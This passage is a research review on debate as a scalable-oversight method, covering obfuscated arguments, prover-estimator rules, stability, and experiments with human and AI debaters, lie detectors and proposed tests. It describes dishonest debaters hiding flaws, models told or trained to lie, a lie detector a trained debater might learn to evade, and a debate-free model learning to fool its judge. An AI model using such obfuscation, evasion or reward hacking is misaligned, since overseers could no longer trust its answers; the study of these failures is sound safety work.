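The copy's answer doesn't have to reveal the flaw. Splitting a claim into ten parts, three times over, gives 1,000 possible final claims, and in 999 debates out of 1,000 the copy will supply sound entries. Under the 2020 rules, the honest debater would probably lose all 999. An honest estimator has given the final claim a probability of 99.9%, so it loses only 0.001 in each of these debates when the prover says "too low". It gains 0.999 in the remaining debate, exactly offsetting those losses.

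A prover that answers partly at random might not have one fixed proof. Guan and colleagues avoid this by saving the prover's random numbers with its state. If a separate second prover repeats one of the answers instead, the chance of catching a false proof shrinks in proportion to the number of questions. Restoring a saved copy avoids this loss and can also be faster than cryptography. When Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic part of an existing proof system with rewinding, its prover ran about twice as fast.

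### Ninety-nine drug trials

The rules must also let an honest prover beat a dishonest estimator, which requires the argument to tolerate small errors. A dishonest estimator tries to deny a true conclusion while keeping its estimate for each subclaim close to the truth, so that the prover has no large error to point to.

Suppose the claim that a drug works counts as true if most of 99 trials support it, and 66 do. To deny the claim outright, the estimator has to imply that at least 17 of those 66 trials don't support it. Even if it spreads its doubt evenly, it must underrate each one by 17/66, or about 26%. The honest prover can then pick any of the 66 and object that the estimate is too low. If only 50 trials support the drug, misjudging one would overturn the result, and the estimator can hide its lie by underrating each one by only 2%.

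Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the claim by at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument:

| What the claim rests on | Mistakes that would overturn it | Doubt needed per trial | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 trials in favour | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 trials in favour | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
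| All 99 trials | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

An estimator's error can shrink by a factor of ρ from one level to the next, so each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. With ρ = 4, an estimator that lies at the start to deny an honest prover one point will lose about four points by the end.

The 2025 preprint instead defined stability by limiting the error in each conditional probability, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the results for the earlier ones. Suppose a claim depends on a majority of three true subclaims, and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. If these errors are independent, the majority fails only 2.8% of the time, so the error seems to shrink between the subclaims and the claim. But the estimator can also assign a 5% chance to each of the three cases in which exactly two subclaims are false. Each subclaim is false in two of those cases, so its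 overall probability of being true is still 90%, but the majority now fails 15% of the time. The preprint's definition excluded this example because once one subclaim is false, each of the others has a 50% chance of being false. The corrected definition limits only the overall probabilities, so it includes such cases. Under it, ρ is never below 1 for a split that matters to the claim, and it is 1.5 in this example.

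With the correction, the estimator has to give probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims, and the proven bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. So although the 66 trials in favour of the drug make a stable argument, the theorem does not guarantee a practical estimator for it. The prover could divide the trials into small groups and take a majority in each, but then ρ multiplies from level to level. It is unknown whether a much smaller estimator would be enough.

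### Correct arguments that earn nothing

An honest estimator can keep a false argument from winning whether or not the argument is stable. An honest prover has no such guarantee, so a correct argument that depends on every step may score no higher than a false one. If ρ equals *q*, as it does when every subclaim must be true, the training signal is no stronger than in a debate where the opponent picks subclaims at random. The safety case sketch treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol returns no answer, but it adds that the protocol would be of little use if this happened for a large share of questions.

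Barnes commented that the rules don't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. A judge could always have ignored every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was telling the honest ones from the others. This objection still applies after the correction, because a long proof remains fragile under the new definition.

Fragile arguments cause the same trouble for a checker who faces a single AI system with no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, think it is natural to require robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes. They suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

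Brown-Cohen and Irving also hoped to build stable arguments by voting over many independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all 99 trials had used pills from the same mislabelled batch, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and a false claim would look stable.

Biased judges cause another problem. One reader of the 2025 post imagined judges who always rate pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. The prover could choose and word the subclaims so that the judges' answers contradicted each other. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and thought other protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

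The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator must adapt to the particular prover it faces. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published rules that remove both restrictions for the same class of stable arguments. The prover states which subclaims are true, and its opponent calculates ρ for the split. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation.

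If the prover falsely claims that 66 of the 99 trials support the drug when most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a claim picked at random is false at least a quarter of the time. After five levels of such splits, the chance of ending at a false claim is still at least 1 in 1,024, so 3,000 debates would have about a 95% chance of exposing the lie. The opponent needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

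These rules use no frozen copies. Each final claim is a complete question that a person can answer, so nobody has to ask the prover for a missing piece of its proof. The rules still reject fragile arguments. The limit that Li and colleagues proved for arguments in which every leaf must be true also generalizes. If the best way to split a claim has stability ρ at each of *d* levels, the number of human answers needed grows in proportion to ρ*ᵈ*.

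## What experiments with human and AI debaters show

The physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 tested rules meant to imitate frozen copies, but nobody measured how much cross-examination helped. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They did not report how often judges did so.

The team had planned a more conventional experiment. At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team meant to show the transcripts to many workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It would compare their verdicts with the answers judges gave before reading anything and after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, but the debates also didn't work reliably with very capable judges who could talk to the debaters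 and spent about an hour on each debate.

The team therefore stopped collecting statistics and looked for rules under which honesty would have an obvious advantage. A target of 90% judge accuracy makes failure easy to see, because judges who met it would get three or more debates out of five wrong less than 1% of the time.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. A good question had to mislead attentive judges, and the debaters had to know and be able to explain the answer. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened, but none of the debaters could explain why. Since the debaters knew the correct answers, the dishonest ones knew that theirs were wrong. In debates like the one about the iceberg, they also knew which step of their argument was wrong, but in the obfuscated arguments they did not.

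Barnes and Christiano later screened the judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one easy physics question, which selected careful readers who didn't already know the subject. Another person, who knew no more physics than the judges and didn't see the debate, explained the wording of the puzzle when debaters asked.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples. But the people who designed the rules played most of the debates themselves and kept changing the rules as they found problems. They published no comparison of the same debates with and without questioning.

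### Two substitutes for a frozen copy

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes, the first of which was backtracking. If a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the round where the statement appeared. The debater confirms what it will answer, and the questioner may choose different objections. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict every answer it needed, so the effect is the same as if both had committed to their answers.

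Backtracking only stops a debater from gaining by a change of meaning. Everyone still remembers what happened later in the debate. It also depends on good faith, which is awkward in an experiment about dishonesty. A debater who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, and the debate might never end.

The second substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write notes on what they mean. If a debater suspects that an opponent has used hindsight to adjust an answer, they can challenge it. The opponent's partner then reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and wins if they can tell which answer came from the person without hindsight.

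Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it. One reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a 30% chance of persuading the judge could raise that to 50% by making a baseless challenge. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version in which the absent partner just answers the questions. This rewards clear notes, but two honest people can still understand the same notes differently.

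With backtracking, the players tell each other beforehand how they will answer, so neither side has a secret. This avoids the problem that made Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with real frozen copies has no equilibrium. Their example of rock-paper-scissors between teams of two shows how a game can lack an equilibrium, if we treat each team as one player on the grounds that training changes both copies together.

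A team does best against any fixed opponent by always playing one move, because teammates who mix their moves will sometimes choose different ones and lose. So in an equilibrium, both teams would have to play fixed moves. But if the two teams' moves are different, the losing team would gain by switching, and if they are the same, both teams would. Training could keep cycling this way without making the debaters more honest.

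### Judges who could ask questions

A larger experiment with people produced quantitative results. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations. After each round, the judge could question the debaters and decide whether to continue.

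With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates. They were right 74% of the time in consultancy, where the judge questioned a single expert who argued for one answer. That answer was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

The dishonest debaters had read the story, so they could know they were wrong and which passages contradicted them. Their opponents could find the same passages in a text of about 28,000 characters. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in human consultancy to "obfuscating", but they mean that the expert kept relevant evidence from the judge. This is closer to Ruth hiding what she knows about the chairs than to Owen not knowing which entry is false. In the human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from honest debaters missing an argument or evidence they could have used.

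Judges could ask questions in both settings, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure what the questions added. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, cites a more direct comparison from 2024, in which Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions didn't improve the debates, whether the judge was a person or a language model. However, in those debates a poorly informed judge was questioning debaters who remembered everything said so far. An informed opponent questioning frozen copies of a debater might do better.

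Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore left such questions out of their own debates but kept them in consultancy, where a weaker model questioned a stronger one. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading, mathematics and science. When the experimenters assigned the answers, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. A consultant assigned the wrong answer often had enough information to know it was wrong, especially if it could read an article that the judge couldn't see.

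The result was different when the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, the consultant was mistaken rather than lying, and the judge found it just as convincing as when it was right. The judge's questions did not expose these mistakes.

### Cross-examining a model about its own mistakes

Questions worked better in an experiment where the questioner looked for contradictions. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model, the examiner, question another, the examinee, about a factual claim the examinee had made. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it judged the claim correct or incorrect. In most of the tests, the same model played both roles with different instructions.

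When the researchers asked GPT-3 whether it was sure of its answers to trivia questions, it retracted about 20% of the false ones. A majority vote over three cross-examinations caught 72% of the false answers, and 83% of the answers it rejected were false. Without follow-up questions, cross-examination caught 65% of the false answers.

Most of these false claims were honest errors. The examinee didn't know it was wrong, whereas Owen knows his total is wrong. For example, one model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, but when the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, it said Hymenaeus. A short series of questions was enough to show that the model had no fixed answer.

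The method failed more often when the errors agreed with one another. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. Asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges met at each vertex, which is a consistent description of a cube. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that the examinee had answered questions wrongly in about half of the cases in which the examiner caught a false claim, but in about 80% of those in which it accepted one. They suggest that in the latter cases the examinee held false beliefs that supported each other. Wrong answers also hurt honest examinees, appearing in 45% of the cases in which the examiner rejected a correct claim.

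The researchers also asked models to produce false answers on purpose. With a majority vote, ChatGPT as examiner rejected between 87% and 99% of these, depending on the set of questions. The examinee could often have known that such a claim was false, but it wasn't instructed before each question to defend the claim. Some of the claims, such as one that placed a town called Fontenay in Antarctica, were easy to reject without any questioning. Unlike a frozen copy, the examinee could also see its earlier answers.

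### Unrelated questions for a model that is lying

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used something much closer to frozen copies. After a model made a statement, they asked it one yes-or-no question, reset the conversation to the point just after the statement, and asked the next. None of their 48 fixed questions was about the statement itself. Some mentioned lying, some were about simple facts, and some were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They then used a simple statistical model to estimate from the pattern of answers whether the statement was a lie.

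In this experiment, the model being questioned did know the truth. The researchers used only questions that it answered correctly under normal instructions, and then told it to lie or trained it to. GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", but its answers to the unrelated questions distinguished its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly. In role-playing scenarios where lying helped the model reach a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, a lie scored higher than an honest statement about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

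The detector responded to lying but hardly at all to falsehood alone. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the estimated probability of a lie stayed low. The detector would probably not single out Owen's false receipt, because he believes every entry. But he knows the total is wrong, so questions asked right after he states it might reveal that he is lying. A judge could then distrust his argument without anyone finding the flaw.

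This method might well fail on a trained debater. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test lies that a model had learned through reinforcement learning, and a debater rewarded for winning might learn to answer the unrelated questions as an honest one would. The score also depended on small changes in wording. After the model lied, they told it to answer the next questions either "correctly" or "truthfully". The detector gave a 76% chance of lying with "correctly" and 17% with "truthfully". The model did lie more often when told to answer "correctly", so the detector seems to track whether a model is inclined to lie next. A debater told to win at all costs might show that inclination even while defending the right answer.

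### Training models to debate

Researchers have since focused on training debaters, usually without letting anyone question them. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one statement about a story without seeing the other's. After 50 steps of training both the debaters and the judge, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a clearer gain from training the debaters. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still saw a gap between helping a judge find the right answer and training a model to give it.

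In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton have one model, Alice, solve a mathematics problem, another, Bob, criticise the solution, and a third judge whether it is correct. When they trained Alice without Bob, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With Bob, its accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training on the true answers.

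Nobody assigned Alice a wrong answer, so a false solution could be an honest mistake or a trick that had earned rewards. Bob argued against every solution, right or wrong, often insisting in bold capitals that it had a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's visible criticism because accuracy collapsed otherwise. A judge might learn to ignore loud objections that don't point to a mistake, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't point to one either. Solutions in competition mathematics are short, so it would be reasonable to ask a frozen copy of Bob which line was wrong.

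*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that rebuttals added nothing on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Judges did just as well with only a solution and one opening speech from a critic, who was free to agree with the solution. This gives little reason to expect cross-examination to help much on such tasks, but it doesn't rule out gains where ambiguity is the main problem.

In May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposed adding cross-examination, borrowed from American school and college debating, where it lasts three minutes after each opening speech. The post was a response to AI critics that saved their best objection for the last turn. Its author found OpenAI's 2020 work only after publishing it. Former competitive debaters replied that human formats were more useful for showing how debates go wrong. The post does not propose using frozen copies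 and reports no experiment.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate, which is meant to withstand obfuscated arguments. The models debated questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the main run. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and its behaviour barely changed during training.

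Guan and Hou's experiment is too small to establish their conclusion that the protocol's incentives don't fit the way such models learn. They updated the prover only once every five rounds of training, or about 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. They also built no arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment could not show whether the protocol works against obfuscation.

### A test with a flaw that neither side can locate

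None of these studies questioned a model about a flaw that it knew existed but could not locate. The sports club's accounts would make a simple test. Experimenters would write 400 receipts, copy them into a list, and change one randomly chosen entry by £200. Both debaters would see the list and know the true total, but neither would see the receipts. The judge would see the list and two conflicting totals, and could look up one receipt.

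Withholding the receipts guarantees that the debaters can't find the false entry. Choosing a hard problem and asking the models whether they can solve it would be less reliable, because a model might pretend that it can't. The experiment would also need cases where questioning ought to help, and sound lists that a dishonest opponent attacks:

| List | What its defender knows | Expected effect of questioning frozen copies |
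|---|---|---|
| One entry changed at random | The total is wrong, but not which entry | The debate still reaches the false entry about once in 400 times |
| One entry invented by the defender | Which entry is false | Copies asked for details may contradict each other |
| A vague heading, such as "this year" | Which meaning makes the total wrong | Copies commit to a meaning, and the opponent attacks the error it creates |
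| Every entry correct | The total is right | Questions find no false entry |

The experimenters would run three kinds of debate on each list: one without questions, one with questions to a debater that remembers the whole debate, and one with questions to frozen copies. The judge would read the same amount of text in each. The experimenters would have to report accuracy separately for sound and false lists, since a judge who rejected every list would be right about all the false ones. With 400 debates of each kind, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%.

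If judges became better at rejecting the randomly altered lists even though the debates reached the false entry no more often, something in the answers must have given the defender away. The transcripts might show whether it was a contradiction, an evasive reply or a change in tone, and the experimenters could check whether honest defenders of sound lists ever showed the same signs.

In this test, the debaters lack information, whereas in most obfuscated arguments they lack computing time. A second version could use the list of intervals from the factoring debate, with a number made by multiplying primes that only the experimenters know. The experimenters could start with numbers too large for the models to factor in the time allowed, then increase the time until the models began to succeed. If the honest debater finds the factor as soon as its opponent does, the extra time is responsible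 for its success, and questions should add little.

Training the debaters under the same rules would show whether their strategies keep cycling, as Barnes and colleagues feared, and whether debaters that start by inventing false entries learn to prefer errors they can't locate. Given the trouble Guan and Hou had, it would be sensible to run the test first with models that can already follow the rules without training.
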